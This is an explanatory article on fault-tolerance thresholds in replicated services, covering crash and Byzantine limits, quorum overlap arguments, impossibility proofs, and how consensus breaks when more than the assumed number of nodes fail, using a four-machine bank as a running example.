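# Fault-Tolerance Thresholds and What Happens When They Are Exceeded

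## What does a fault-tolerance threshold promise?

A fault-tolerance threshold is the largest number of components that can fail before the proof that the system works stops applying. The idea is used in distributed computing, where several machines run copies of one service so that people can keep using it when some machines break. Under the best-known limits, a system may withstand the failure of fewer than half or fewer than a third of its machines, depending on the kind of failure and how the network behaves.

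A service on a single machine is only as dependable as that machine, as Schneider notes in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990). Liskov points out in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* that saving data to disk preserves it, but customers still can't get it while the machine is down. To keep the data available, other machines have to hold copies.

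Suppose a bank keeps a customer's balance of 100 euros on four machines, A, B, C and D. A deposit of 50 euros and an instruction to add 10 per cent interest arrive at almost the same moment. A machine that handles the deposit first ends up with 165 euros, and one that handles the interest first ends up with 160. If the machines handle the two requests in different orders, their copies of the balance will disagree even though no machine has failed.

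The general remedy is state machine replication. Lampson, in *The ABCD's of Paxos*, gives it as a short recipe: write the service as a deterministic program, make n copies, and feed every copy the same sequence of inputs. If the copies also start in the same state, they must produce the same outputs. The hard part is "the same sequence", and this is the job of consensus, the task of getting all non-faulty nodes to settle on the same value or the same sequence of commands. (A node, or replica, is one of the n machines or programs that run a copy.)

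A replicated service needs both consistency and liveness, but protecting one can make the other harder to achieve. Consistency, which many papers call "safety", means that no two non-faulty nodes settle on conflicting results, so A never settles on the deposit as the first request while B settles on the interest. Liveness means that valid requests eventually take effect. Either property is easy to achieve alone. Four machines could stay consistent by refusing every request, or answer immediately by never consulting each other.

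### Faults, timing and signatures

The number of failures a system can withstand depends first on what a failed node can do. The milder kind of failure is a crash fault, in which the node stops and sends nothing more. A node with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including equivocate, which means sending different messages to different nodes when the protocol requires the same message for all. For example, node D might report a balance of 160 to A and 165 to B. Papers often describe such a node as "lying", but a software bug or a damaged circuit can have the same effect as an attacker.

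Assuming Byzantine faults is attractive because it requires almost no assumptions about how faulty machines behave. A design that relies on faulty machines to stop sending messages can fail when one of them continues. Schneider therefore recommends Byzantine tolerance for life-critical systems, but thinks that for most other applications it is enough to assume that failed components stop and that the others can detect it.

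Timing matters because a node learns about the others only through messages. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), set out the three models that the field still uses. In a synchronous system, message delays and differences in processor speed have known upper bounds. If the bound on message delay is one second and A has heard nothing from D after one second, D is faulty. In an asynchronous system no such bounds exist, so A cannot tell whether D has crashed or its message is still on the way. Partial synchrony lies between the two. In its most common version, delays are unbounded for an unknown time and bounded afterwards. Dwork and colleagues describe this version as a game against an adversary. The adversary picks the bound, the designer sees it and supplies a protocol, and the adversary then picks the moment from which the bound must hold.

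A digital signature is a piece of data that only the sender of a message can produce and that anyone can check. Suppose D tells A, "B reported 160." Without signatures, A cannot tell whether B reported this or D invented it. If B signs its reports, D can withhold one but cannot alter one undetected. A faulty D can still equivocate by signing 160 for A and 165 for B, but A and B can expose D by comparing the two statements, since only D could have signed both.

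### The Byzantine generals

The theory grew out of work on SIFT, a flight-control computer that engineers at SRI International, a research institute in California, were building in the 1970s. SIFT relied on several processors doing the same work, and they had to agree on the time, on sensor readings and on which of them had failed. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) reports that the project at first "naively assumed" that simple majority voting would be enough. According to Lamport's later note on the paper, people generally believed at the time that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them.

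Three processors cannot be guaranteed to agree if one of them is faulty and can send conflicting values to the other two in unsigned messages. Pease and colleagues asked for a procedure that gives all non-faulty processors the same list of values, one for each processor, with the correct value for every non-faulty processor. They proved that, with unsigned messages, such a procedure exists if and only if n ≥ 3m + 1, where n is the number of processors and m is the largest possible number of faulty ones. Tolerating one fault therefore requires at least four processors.

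The four-processor procedure takes two rounds. Suppose the bank's machines need to agree on the time. In the first round, each machine sends its clock reading to the other three, and in the second, each passes on the readings it received. A now has three reports of D's reading, one each from B, C and D. If at least two of them match, A records that value, and otherwise it records a blank. If D is faulty and sends three different readings, the other three machines relay them correctly, so they all hold the same three reports and record the same result. If D is working and C garbles D's reading, A still has two correct reports and records the correct value.

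Two years later the same three researchers, Lamport, Shostak and Pease, retold the problem as a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, but some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be his. With oral messages this is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, but with unforgeable signed messages it is possible for any number of traitors. Lamport's note on the paper explains that he had seen how much attention a puzzle about dining philosophers attracted, and wanted a story for a problem he thought more important.

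The paper also explains why having all processors read the same wire, an idea that occurs to most engineers, does not solve the problem. A faulty input unit can put a marginal signal on the wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. It is less clear whether aircraft builders understood this. Lamport's evidence is a single 1997 email from a former Boeing employee, who said the designers of Boeing's passenger planes knew of the problem, but those working on its military aircraft and on the space station in the late 1980s and early 1990s did not understand it.

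### A conditional guarantee

Each result has the form *if at most f nodes are faulty, then consistency and liveness hold*, where f is the fault bound (older papers write t or m). Schneider calls a system "t fault tolerant" if it meets its specification provided that no more than t of its components become faulty during some interval of interest.

When the condition holds, the guarantee is strong. Dwork and colleagues' definition of a correct protocol covers every set of at least n − t correct processors and every run that respects the timing assumptions. Even if an attacker who controls machine D studies the protocol and sends the worst possible messages at the worst moment, A, B and C will still agree. The only element of chance is the tiny probability that someone forges a signature.

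When the condition fails, there is no guarantee, though the system might continue to operate correctly, as Schneider explains in a footnote. The theorem doesn't cover runs with f + 1 faulty nodes, and what happens in them depends on the protocol.

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) shows how the condition applies in a working system. A client sends its request to one replica, the primary. The primary passes it to the others, the replicas agree on its place in the sequence, and each executes it and replies directly to the client. The client accepts a result once f + 1 replicas have sent it, because at least one of them must be sound. With four machines, f is 1, so the bank's customer needs two matching replies.

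The guarantee in their paper has conditions beyond the limit f on faulty nodes. The attacker must be unable to break the cryptography. Liveness, though not consistency, also requires that message delays do not keep growing faster than time passes. The paper also assumes that nodes fail independently. This takes some effort to arrange under attack, so the paper suggests giving each machine different software, a different root password and a different administrator.

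The guarantee itself is also limited, because machines can agree on a wrong value. Lamport and colleagues warn that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their algorithms can only make every processor use the same one. If a clerk types 5,000 euros instead of 500, four healthy machines will agree on 5,000. The guarantee doesn't cover secrecy either. Castro and Liskov note that a single faulty replica may leak what it knows.

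Where does f come from? The designer chooses it. Schneider stresses that the figure is unrelated to the reliability of the parts, so four worn-out machines and four excellent ones running the same protocol are both 1-fault tolerant. He counts this as an advantage, because the number makes the assumption explicit, where a figure such as the mean time between failures hides it. The statistics come back in when someone has to pick f, since a sensible choice depends on the exceedance probability, the probability that more than f nodes are faulty at the same time. (Schneider writes "t or more", though by his own definition the t-th failure is still harmless.)

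The designer sets f as a constant in the software, and the protocol usually cannot check whether the number of faulty nodes exceeds it. Without a bound on message delays, a crashed node looks the same as a slow one. A Byzantine node can follow the rules for months. The algorithm of Pease and colleagues need not reveal which processors are faulty, because the sound ones can agree without knowing. If two of the bank's machines send the customer the same wrong balance, the client software counts two matching answers and accepts the balance, as it would if both were correct.

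### The limits

The table gives the smallest number of nodes that can tolerate f faulty ones. It combines Dwork and colleagues' results for a single decision with Schneider's replica counts. In "Broadcast", one designated node sends a value, and all non-faulty nodes must end up with the same value, which must be the sender's if the sender is not faulty. "Replication" is the full service that the bank needs.

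| Fault type | Signatures | Broadcast, synchronous | Replication, synchronous | Replication, partially synchronous | Replication, asynchronous (deterministic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | not needed | f + 1 | f + 1 | 2f + 1 | impossible, even for f = 1 |
| Byzantine | yes | f + 1 | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 | impossible, even for f = 1 |
| Byzantine | no | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | impossible, even for f = 1 |

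The partially synchronous column is the relevant one for most systems on real networks, and it is the source of the familiar limits of one half for crashes and one third for Byzantine faults. In this model, seven machines can tolerate three crashes but only two Byzantine faults. Roughgarden (2021) states in lecture notes that agreement and replication are possible in this model under Byzantine faults if and only if f < n/3, with or without signatures.

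The last column rests on a theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson that applies only to deterministic protocols. *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus* (Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer, 1987) summarises the theorem as a proof that consensus in a completely asynchronous system cannot tolerate even one failure. Protocols that use random choices can tolerate failures, but they finish with overwhelming probability rather than certainty. They are still subject to the one-third limit for Byzantine faults, because whatever is impossible under partial synchrony is also impossible under asynchrony (Decentralized Thoughts blog, 2021).

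Synchronous protocols tolerate more faulty nodes than asynchronous ones, but only while every message arrives in time. Blum, Katz and Loss (2020) call the two kinds incomparable in *Network-Agnostic State Machine Replication*, so the table is not a ranking.

The row for signed messages contains the largest gap between broadcast and replication. The Dolev–Strong protocol of 1983 achieves synchronous broadcast however many nodes are faulty, by having honest nodes cross-check signed messages over several rounds. If C and D are both faulty, A and B can still use the protocol to agree on 165 euros, but a customer who took no part in it and asks all four machines can get 165 twice and 900 twice. According to Decentralized Thoughts, replication requires an agreement that the nodes can prove to others, which Dolev–Strong does not supply. Roughgarden (2021) similarly observes that many applications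 of replication are useful only when a strict majority of the nodes are honest.

The same gap probably explains a discrepancy in the early literature. According to the 1980 paper, authenticated messages allow agreement with any number of faulty processors. According to Lamport's note on that paper, 2n + 1 processors are enough for n faults when messages are signed. The first claim is right for processors that only need to agree among themselves. A flight computer also has to move a rudder, and the mechanism that moves it needs a majority of correct outputs, which takes 2n + 1 processors if n are faulty.

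## Why can almost half of the nodes crash, but fewer than a third lie?

Both limits come from counting votes. In most replicated services, a decision becomes final once enough nodes, called a quorum, have voted for it. The designer chooses the quorum size, q. A larger quorum better protects consistency, but fewer failures can then stall the service.

If f nodes may be silent, a node that waits for more than n − f votes could wait forever. Liveness therefore requires q ≤ n − f.

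Consistency depends on how many nodes any two quorums share. Two quorums of size q have 2q members in total, counting shared nodes twice. Since there are only n nodes, at least 2q − n of them must belong to both quorums. With four nodes and a quorum of three, any two quorums share at least two nodes.

If nodes only crash, it is enough for any two quorums to share one node. Suppose the bank runs three machines with a quorum of two. A, the current leader, and B have settled on the deposit as the first request. Then A crashes and C takes over as leader. Before C proposes anything, it needs replies from a quorum, which can only be B and C. B's reply shows that the deposit is already first, so C keeps it there. The shared node can't be dead, because it has just replied. So the requirement is 2q − n ≥ 1. Substituting the largest quorum that liveness allows, q = n − f, gives n − 2f ≥ 1, or n > 2f.

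The two quorums that overlap need not be the same size. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) gives the conditions for Raft, a popular protocol for crash faults. The sizes of the quorum that stores a request and the quorum that elects a new leader must add up to more than n, and any two election quorums must overlap so that the nodes can't elect two leaders at once. A group of five machines could therefore store each request on only two of them if electing a leader required four. This saves work on every request, but the service can replace a leader only while at most one machine is down.

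With Byzantine faults, an overlap of one node is not enough, because that node may vote for the deposit in one quorum and for the interest in the other. A correct node votes only once for each place in the sequence, so if two conflicting decisions both reached a quorum, every node in the overlap must have voted twice and must be faulty. An overlap of more than f nodes prevents this, since at most f are faulty. The requirement becomes 2q − n ≥ f + 1, and with q = n − f this gives n ≥ 3f + 1.

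The extra f is needed because the f nodes that don't answer may be honest but on slow connections, while f of the n − f votes that do arrive may be lies. The service has to proceed without the missing votes, so the honest votes that arrive must outnumber the lies.

Castro and Liskov's protocol, PBFT, relies on the overlap twice for each request. In the first vote, a quorum confirms that the primary has proposed the same request for the same place in the sequence, which stops a faulty primary from getting two different requests accepted there. But it's possible that only one node has seen this quorum. If the primary then fails, its successor might have no record of the request. So the nodes vote again to confirm that they have seen the first quorum, and they execute the request only when the second vote also reaches a quorum. Any quorum that a new primary consults will then include an honest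 node with a record of the request.

### Four machines, seven machines, and the ones in between

With four machines, one may lie. The quorum is three, so any two quorums share at least two machines, at most one of which is lying. With seven machines, two may lie, the quorum is five, and any two quorums share at least three machines. If the seven machines can crash but not lie, a quorum of four is enough and three machines may fail.

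Four machines can tolerate one liar, but tolerating two takes seven. The system must stay live when two machines are silent, so a quorum can be at most three machines out of five, and two such quorums may share only one machine, which could be a liar. With six machines, quorums of four may share only two, and both could be liars. With seven, any two quorums of five share at least three machines, so at least one of those is honest.

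A fifth machine can even make the bank less safe unless the quorum grows from three to four. Saraswat and Nag (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain protocols that settle transactions quickly, state that quorums of 2f + 1 nodes overlap in at least f + 1 nodes whenever n ≥ 3f + 1. This holds only when n = 3f + 1. With five machines and f = 1, the quorums {A, B, C} and {C, D, E} share only C, and if C lies, the bank can settle on both orders.

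### Separate limits for consistency and liveness

The fifth machine does buy something, but the single number f conceals it. Let a be the largest number of faulty nodes for which consistency is guaranteed, and let b be the same for liveness. Liveness now requires q ≤ n − b, and consistency requires 2q − n > a. Putting these together,

a < 2q − n ≤ 2(n − b) − n = n − 2b,

so a + 2b < n. Setting a = b = f gives back 3f < n. Setting a = 0 gives 2b < n, the limit for crashes, since a node that can only crash never votes twice.

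| Machines (n) | Quorum (q) | Smallest overlap | Faults tolerated for consistency (a) | Faults tolerated for liveness (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Five machines with a quorum of four stay consistent with two liars, while four machines tolerate only one. Two silent machines still stop the service. Frank and colleagues derive the same condition for PBFT: if all quorums have size q, it is consistent exactly when there are fewer than 2q − n Byzantine nodes. They point out that under the usual way of counting there is no reason to deploy the fifth machine, because f is 1 either way, although they estimate that it makes a consistency violation at least 40 times less likely.

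A bank might well want a to be larger than b, since closing for an afternoon is better than paying out the same money twice. Another reason is that some attackers want to falsify the record but not stop the service, perhaps because they earn money from running it. According to *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum* (2023), tolerating such "alive-but-corrupt" nodes on top of ordinary Byzantine ones amounts to having a higher limit for consistency than for liveness.

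The literature usually expresses this trade in fractions. *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) considers one adversary that controls less than a fraction α of the nodes and another that controls less than a fraction β. Under partial synchrony, a protocol can guarantee consistency against the first and liveness against the second if and only if α + 2β ≤ 1. The condition uses ≤ rather than < only because the definitions of α and β already say "less than". For the five machines above, α = 1/2 and β = 1/4 make α + 2β exactly 1, so a protocol can guarantee consistency when the adversary controls up to two machines (fewer than 2.5) and liveness when it controls at most one (fewer than 1.25).

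### Three machines and one liar

So far this shows only that protocols which count votes in this way obey the limits. Pease and colleagues proved in 1980 that no protocol using unsigned messages can tolerate one liar among three machines, even if it uses more rounds of messages or cross-checks the answers. *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) gives a much simpler argument.

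Suppose a protocol for machines A, B and C tolerates one liar without using signatures. Each machine starts with a proposal, either 160 or 165. All working machines must end with the same answer, and if they all started with the same proposal, that proposal must be the answer.

To work out what the programs would do, we can imagine a ring of six machines running two copies of each program, connected in the order A, B, C, A′, B′, C′ and back to A. None of the machines is faulty. Each still has one neighbour running each of the other two programs, as in the original triangle. A, B and C start with 160, and A′, B′ and C′ start with 165.

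B and C are neighbours, and both start with 160. B's other neighbour is A, and C's is A′. B and C receive messages that they could also receive in a real triangle where A is the liar and sends them different messages. The protocol is supposed to work in that triangle, so B and C must both answer 160. Similarly, A′ and B′ both start with 165 and receive messages that a lying C could have sent them, so they must both answer 165.

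But C and A′ are neighbours too. The messages they receive could come from a triangle where B is the liar, and in that triangle the two working machines must agree. C has answered 160 and A′ has answered 165, so the protocol can't exist.

The result extends to larger systems. If a protocol could handle two liars among six machines, three machines could each run two of the six programs, and one liar would control only two programs. That would give a protocol for three machines and one liar, which is impossible. The same argument rules out a protocol for n machines and f liars whenever n ≤ 3f.

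The argument doesn't rely on message delays, so the one-third limit for unsigned messages holds even when every message arrives on time. However, the liar must be able to invent other machines' statements. In the last step, B has to convince C that B is talking to an A that started with 160, when the real A started with 165. B can't do this if A signs its messages.

### When the network splits

Signatures therefore invalidate the ring argument, but they don't raise the limit under partial synchrony. Dwork and colleagues proved this by considering cases where messages arrive late, and they used the same method to prove the limit for crashes.

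Suppose four machines, A, B, C and D, run a protocol that is claimed to tolerate two crashes. If C and D are dead from the start and A and B both propose 160, A and B must answer without them, say within ten seconds. Their answer has to be 160, because they cannot distinguish this case from one in which C and D are alive, also propose 160 and have a slow connection, where 160 is the only permitted answer. Likewise, if A and B are dead and C and D both propose 165, C and D will answer 165, also within ten seconds.

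Now suppose all four machines are healthy. A and B propose 160, C and D propose 165, and every message between the two pairs takes eleven seconds. For the first ten seconds, each pair receives the same messages it would receive if the other pair had crashed, so A and B answer 160 while C and D answer 165. The protocol has violated consistency with no faults. Partial synchrony permits the eleven-second delay because it allows delays of any length during the initial period.

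Even with signed messages, one Byzantine machine out of three can make the other two disagree. Any one machine might have crashed, so A and B must be able to decide without C, and B and C must be able to decide without A. Suppose A proposes 160, C proposes 165, and B is the liar. B behaves like a working machine towards both, but proposes 160 to A and 165 to C. If the messages between A and C arrive only after both have decided, A decides on 160 and C on 165.

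B has forged nothing here. A and C can expose its two contradictory statements once their messages get through, but by then it is too late.

The same construction shows that under partial synchrony, every protocol needs a + 2b < n to guarantee both consistency and liveness, whether or not it uses quorums. If n ≤ a + 2b, the nodes can be divided into a middle group of at most a nodes and two outer groups of at most b nodes each. To be live, the protocol must let the middle group reach a decision with either outer group while the other is silent. If the middle group lies and the network delays all messages between the outer groups, the outer groups will decide on different values.

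### What signatures buy when messages arrive on time

If every message arrives within a known time, A and C can exchange B's two statements before they decide. The Dolev–Strong protocol uses such exchanges to achieve broadcast with any number of faulty nodes. The protocol is subtler than it looks, and Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains it by starting with a version that fails.

Suppose D has to send a balance to A, B and C, and at most one of the four machines is faulty. In round one D sends a signed value, and in round two each machine forwards what it received. A machine that has seen exactly one value accepts it. Otherwise it uses a default. This works if D sends different values in round one, because the forwarding exposes them. But it fails if D stays silent in round one and sends 165 to A alone in round two. A then accepts 165 while B and C use the default, and there is no third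 round in which A could tell them about the value.

Dolev and Strong solve this by requiring more signatures each round. In round k, a node accepts a value only if it carries the signatures of k different nodes, starting with the sender's. The node then adds its own signature and sends the value to everybody in the next round. After f + 1 rounds, each node applies the same rule as before, choosing the value if it has accepted exactly one and the default otherwise.

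Why does this work? If an honest node accepts a value before the last round, it still has time to pass it on. If it accepts one in the last round, the value carries f + 1 signatures. At least one of them belongs to an honest node, which has already sent the value to everybody. Either way, a value that reaches one honest node reaches them all. (A node needs to forward only two different values, since two are enough to make everyone take the default.)

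With C and D both faulty, the protocol takes three rounds. Suppose D sends A the value 165 in round three, signed by D and C. A rejects it because a third signature is missing. Only B could have supplied that signature, and if B had signed the value, B would have sent it to every other machine.

The argument does not depend on the proportion of honest nodes. The protocol is slow, however, because each round must last as long as the longest permitted delay, and with 98 faulty nodes out of 100 it needs 99 rounds. Dolev and Strong proved in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds. Wan et al. (2025) note that protocols that use random choices can finish sooner when most nodes are honest.

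### Customers who were not watching

Dolev–Strong depends on each node knowing when a message arrived. A node accepts a value with two signatures if it arrives in round two, but rejects it if it arrives in round three. As Decentralized Thoughts points out, a node can't prove to others when it received something, so a customer who asks the next day and gets conflicting answers has no way to check them.

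No other protocol can avoid this for a customer who only listens. Sridhar, Tas and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right* with what they call a split-brain attack. If the bank's service is to stay live with two of its four machines silent, the other two must be able to convince a customer on their own. Suppose those two are faulty. They can simulate two complete runs of the protocol, one with the deposit first and one with the interest first, and show each to a different customer. Each customer sees what looks like an honest run with two machines down, so one accepts a balance of 165 and the other 160.

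In general, if a service stays live when b nodes are silent, the remaining n − b nodes can convince a customer. To stay consistent when the number of faulty nodes is a, the service then needs a < n − b, or a + b < n. If both limits equal f, this becomes n > 2f, so more than half of the nodes must be honest.

Sridhar and colleagues find that consistency and liveness are both possible with 99 per cent of the nodes faulty if clients follow the protocol continuously from the start and pass on the messages they receive. This might suit a company that runs a blockchain explorer, but it is demanding for a shop that checks for payments during business hours. If clients pass on messages but are sometimes offline, no protocol can guarantee both properties once half the nodes are faulty. Under partial synchrony, the limits are the same for all types of client.

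For ordinary customers, consistency requires a < n − b when messages arrive on time and a < n − 2b when they may not. The second bound subtracts b twice because a silent node on a slow network may be healthy and may be deciding on a different value. When messages arrive on time, healthy nodes receive one another's messages soon enough to avoid deciding on different values.

Decades of further work have made the protocols more efficient without changing these limits. The algorithms in *Optimal Adaptive Multi-Valued Byzantine Agreement* (2026) reduce how much data nodes exchange, but they still tolerate fewer than n/2 faults under synchrony with signatures and fewer than n/3 under asynchrony.

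But a designer doesn't have to choose between the two timing models in advance. *Multi-Threshold Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Momose and Ren, 2021) presents a replication protocol that stays live with up to a third of its nodes faulty under either model. Its consistency limit is two thirds when messages arrive on time and one third when they don't. With seven machines, the bank's records would stay consistent with four liars in the first case and two in the second.

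## What happens when one node more than assumed fails?

One extra Byzantine node can make two conflicting decisions final. Suppose the bank runs 100 nodes with the usual Byzantine fault settings of f = 33 and a quorum of 67. A Byzantine leader sends some nodes the deposit as the first request and the others the interest. Each honest node votes once, for the request it received, while each Byzantine node votes for both.

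With 33 liars, if 34 of the 67 honest nodes vote for the deposit, 33 vote for the interest, and the liars vote for both, the deposit gets 34 + 33 = 67 votes and becomes final, while the interest falls one short with 33 + 33 = 66. No split of the honest votes can make both final, because two quorums need 134 votes and the nodes can cast only 67 + 2 × 33 = 133.

If one more node starts lying, the nodes can cast 66 + 2 × 34 = 134 votes, exactly enough to give two requests 67 each. If the 66 honest nodes split evenly, each request gets 33 + 34 = 67 votes and both become final. Half of the honest nodes then record a balance of 165 euros and the other half record 160.

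The 34 liars can get both requests to 67 votes only if the 66 honest nodes split evenly. If the honest nodes split 34 to 32, or if one crashes before voting, one request falls a vote short. Additional liars leave more room for error, because with b liars each request needs only 67 − b honest votes.

| Liars | Honest nodes | Honest votes each request needs | Honest splits that make both requests final |
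|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 67 | 34 | none |
| 34 | 66 | 33 | 33–33 only |
| 40 | 60 | 27 | 27–33 to 33–27 |
| 50 | 50 | 17 | 17–33 to 33–17 |
| 67 | 33 | 0 | any |

If a coin toss decided which request each honest node received, 34 liars would get the split they need about 10 per cent of the time. With 40 liars the chance would be about 63 per cent, and with 50 about 98 per cent. An attacker would try to arrange the split rather than leave it to chance.

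Ethereum, a blockchain whose nodes vote in proportion to the money they have deposited, has the same weak point. A block becomes final when nodes holding two thirds of the deposits have voted for it. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, a page on the project's website, explains that an attacker with 34 per cent of the deposits could reach 67 per cent on each of two branches by splitting the remaining 66 per cent evenly between them. When its turn came to propose a block, the attacker would have to propose two and vote for both with its whole deposit. It would also need some control over when messages arrive, so that each block reached about half of the honest voters first.

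### What two liars can tell a customer

Deceiving a customer can be much easier than splitting the honest nodes. In the four-machine bank, a customer accepts a balance once two replies match, so if C and D are both dishonest, they can send the same false balance without involving A and B. They have to answer first, because A and B will also send matching replies. This shouldn't be difficult, since in PBFT A and B reply only after two rounds of voting.

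Li and Mazières, in *Beyond One-third Faulty Replicas in Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems*, list what an attacker who controls two of four servers can do to a client:

- The attacker can invent operations. C and D might report a transfer that nobody ordered, or a balance that no sequence of real requests could produce.
- The attacker can undo operations that clients have already seen. A customer whose balance was 150 euros after a deposit might find it back at 100 an hour later.
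- The attacker can reorder operations, so that one customer sees the deposit first and another sees the interest first.

In one example, four machines decide whose card opens which door on a campus. With PBFT, someone who controls two of the machines can open every door, including those he never had permission to open, and leave no record of it.

The same attack works in the 100-node system, where a client accepts an answer after 34 matching replies. The 34 faulty nodes only have to send the same false answer before 34 matching honest replies arrive, and they don't need an even split. A client that required 67 matching replies would be safer, because at least 33 would have to come from honest nodes, but it would usually wait longer.

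Honest machines are harder to deceive than customers. If customers sign their requests, A and B can reject any request without a valid signature, so C and D can't make them carry out an invented transfer. But C and D can still give A and B real requests in different orders. Li and Mazières describe an attack in which two customers send requests at about the same time. C and D delay all messages between A and B, form one quorum with A and another with B, and settle on a different order in each.

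After such a split, the honest machines have conflicting records, each backed by a full quorum of votes. An attacker with $1,000 in his account could then withdraw it at one branch and, as Li and Mazières point out, again at a branch that relies on the other record.

The damage dishonest nodes can do also depends on what the other nodes check. Ethereum's nodes execute every transaction themselves and reject invalid ones. According to *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, an attacker therefore can't create new money or empty other people's accounts. The attacker can still reorder or exclude transactions, and with two thirds of the deposits can spend money, rewrite the record and spend the same money again.

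The 34 liars could also stop the service, either by refusing to vote, which would leave the 66 honest nodes one vote short of a quorum, or by repeatedly calling for a new leader. In PBFT, a node joins a change of leader after receiving requests from enough other nodes, and Frank and colleagues explain that this number must be large enough to include at least one honest node. With f = 33 the number is 34, so 34 liars can force one leader change after another without any honest node's support.

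### When too many nodes crash

Now suppose the bank runs five machines with a protocol for crash faults, where a quorum is three and f is 2. If C, D and E crash, A and B can't form a quorum, so the service halts. It doesn't give a wrong answer, because any two quorums of three share a machine, however many have crashed, and a crashed machine never votes twice.

A and B must refuse to report balances as well as change them, because C, D and E could have committed a deposit just before they failed, without A or B receiving a record of it. If one of the three restarts with its disk intact, it brings back the record and the service can continue.

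If only C, D and E stored the deposit and all three disks are destroyed, the deposit is lost, even though the bank has confirmed it to the customer. Operators risk the same loss if they reconfigure A and B to carry on alone.

Even one lost disk can cause a violation if the machine rejoins without restoring its state. Suppose C returns with an empty disk. A, B and C are a quorum, and none of them has a record of the deposit, so they can choose the interest as the first request while D and E still have the deposit as the first. Only one machine has failed and f is 2, but the proof applies only if each machine either stays silent or remembers how it voted. Castro and Liskov give a replica that destroys its own state as an example of arbitrary behaviour, which makes C's fault Byzantine. To prevent this, a repaired machine should copy the current state from a quorum of the others before it votes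 again.

Protocols for Byzantine faults also halt if too many nodes merely crash. With 34 of the 100 nodes down, the other 66 can't form a quorum, but their records remain consistent. Ethereum likewise stops finalising blocks if nodes holding more than a third of the deposits go offline. In May 2023, finality on the live network was delayed because unexpectedly many nodes had crashed.

Actual software doesn't always stop this cleanly. *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues, 2018) examined 136 failures in 25 widely used distributed systems, all of which began when a network fault cut some machines off from others. Most of the failures had catastrophic effects such as data loss. A proof that a protocol halts safely doesn't cover bugs in the program that implements it, or in other programs that depend on it.

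### From a lapsed guarantee to an actual violation

It is tempting to treat "more than f nodes are faulty" as if it meant "the records are wrong". Three different statements are involved:

1. The guarantee lapses as soon as more than f nodes are faulty, whatever is wrong with them.
2. A violation becomes possible if there is some way for the faulty nodes to behave, and some order in which messages could arrive, that would lead honest nodes to conflicting decisions.
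3. A violation occurs if the nodes and the network actually behave that way.

Exceeding the assumed number of faults voids the guarantee but does not always make a violation possible. For example, two Byzantine machines out of five exceed the usual limit of f = 1, but the records stay consistent if the quorum is four. The table shows other cases for the 100 nodes.

| State of the 100 nodes | Guarantee for f = 33 | Can conflicting requests become final? | Outcome |
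|---|---|---|---|
| 33 liars | holds | no | the service keeps working |
| 34 crashed | lapsed | no | the service halts until one returns |
| 20 liars and 14 crashed | lapsed | no | the service halts if every liar stays silent |
| 34 liars that have followed the rules so far | lapsed | yes | the records are consistent so far |
| 34 liars that vote twice, honest nodes split 33–33 | lapsed | yes | two conflicting requests are final |

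In the third row, only the 20 lying nodes count towards Frank and colleagues' limit for consistency in PBFT. For liveness, a crashed node does as much harm as a lying one.

They call a combination of working and failed nodes safe only if every possible run ends in agreement. A combination with 34 liars is therefore unsafe even if none of the 34 ever sends a conflicting vote. This means they calculate the probability that a violation is possible, and actual violations should be rarer.

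The worst case is more likely when someone is trying to cause it. Castro and Liskov's proof allows for an adversary that can coordinate the faulty nodes, delay messages and inject new ones, but nothing directs an ordinary breakdown toward the worst case.

First, the faulty nodes have to support the same two requests. Suppose 34 nodes have damaged memory and each votes for a different meaningless value. None of these values gets close to the required 67 votes. The 66 honest nodes are one vote short, so the service stalls without reaching a wrong decision. But faulty nodes can also agree without malice. If 34 nodes run the same faulty program, they may all compute the same wrong balance, and a client will accept it if their replies arrive first.

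The Byzantine nodes also need to split the honest nodes almost evenly to make conflicting decisions final. In PBFT this is easiest if the primary is Byzantine, because it can send one proposal to some honest nodes and a conflicting proposal to the rest.

If the primary is honest, all the honest nodes receive the same proposal, so the liars need control of the network. They must help 33 honest nodes settle on the deposit while cutting off the other 33. Then they must trigger a change of primary in which only the liars and the 33 nodes they cut off take part. The liars conceal the deposit, so the new primary, even if honest, has no evidence that it is already final.

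### One liar in a system built for crashes

A system can also exceed its assumptions when the number of faulty nodes is well within the limit, if those nodes fail in a way the protocol doesn't allow for. Castro and Liskov warn in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* that techniques designed for nodes that stop or skip steps may fail if a single component fails in any other way.

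*CFT-Forensics* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways one lying machine can break Raft or Paxos, an older protocol for crash faults. In the first, the leader lies. Suppose the bank's five machines run Raft with A as leader. A sends the deposit to B and C as the first request, and sends the interest to D and E as the first request. Each pair forms a quorum of three with A, so both requests become final as the first.

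In the second attack the leader is honest, and the dishonest machine, A, needs to cast only one false vote. A, D and E have settled on the deposit, but slow connections have kept B and C from learning of it. B now stands for election as leader. Raft lets a machine vote for a candidate only if the candidate's records are at least as recent as its own, so A should refuse. A votes for B anyway, as if it had never seen the deposit. Votes from A, C and B itself give B three out of five, so it becomes leader and settles on the interest as the first request. An honest machine that had lost its disk would cast the same vote as A.

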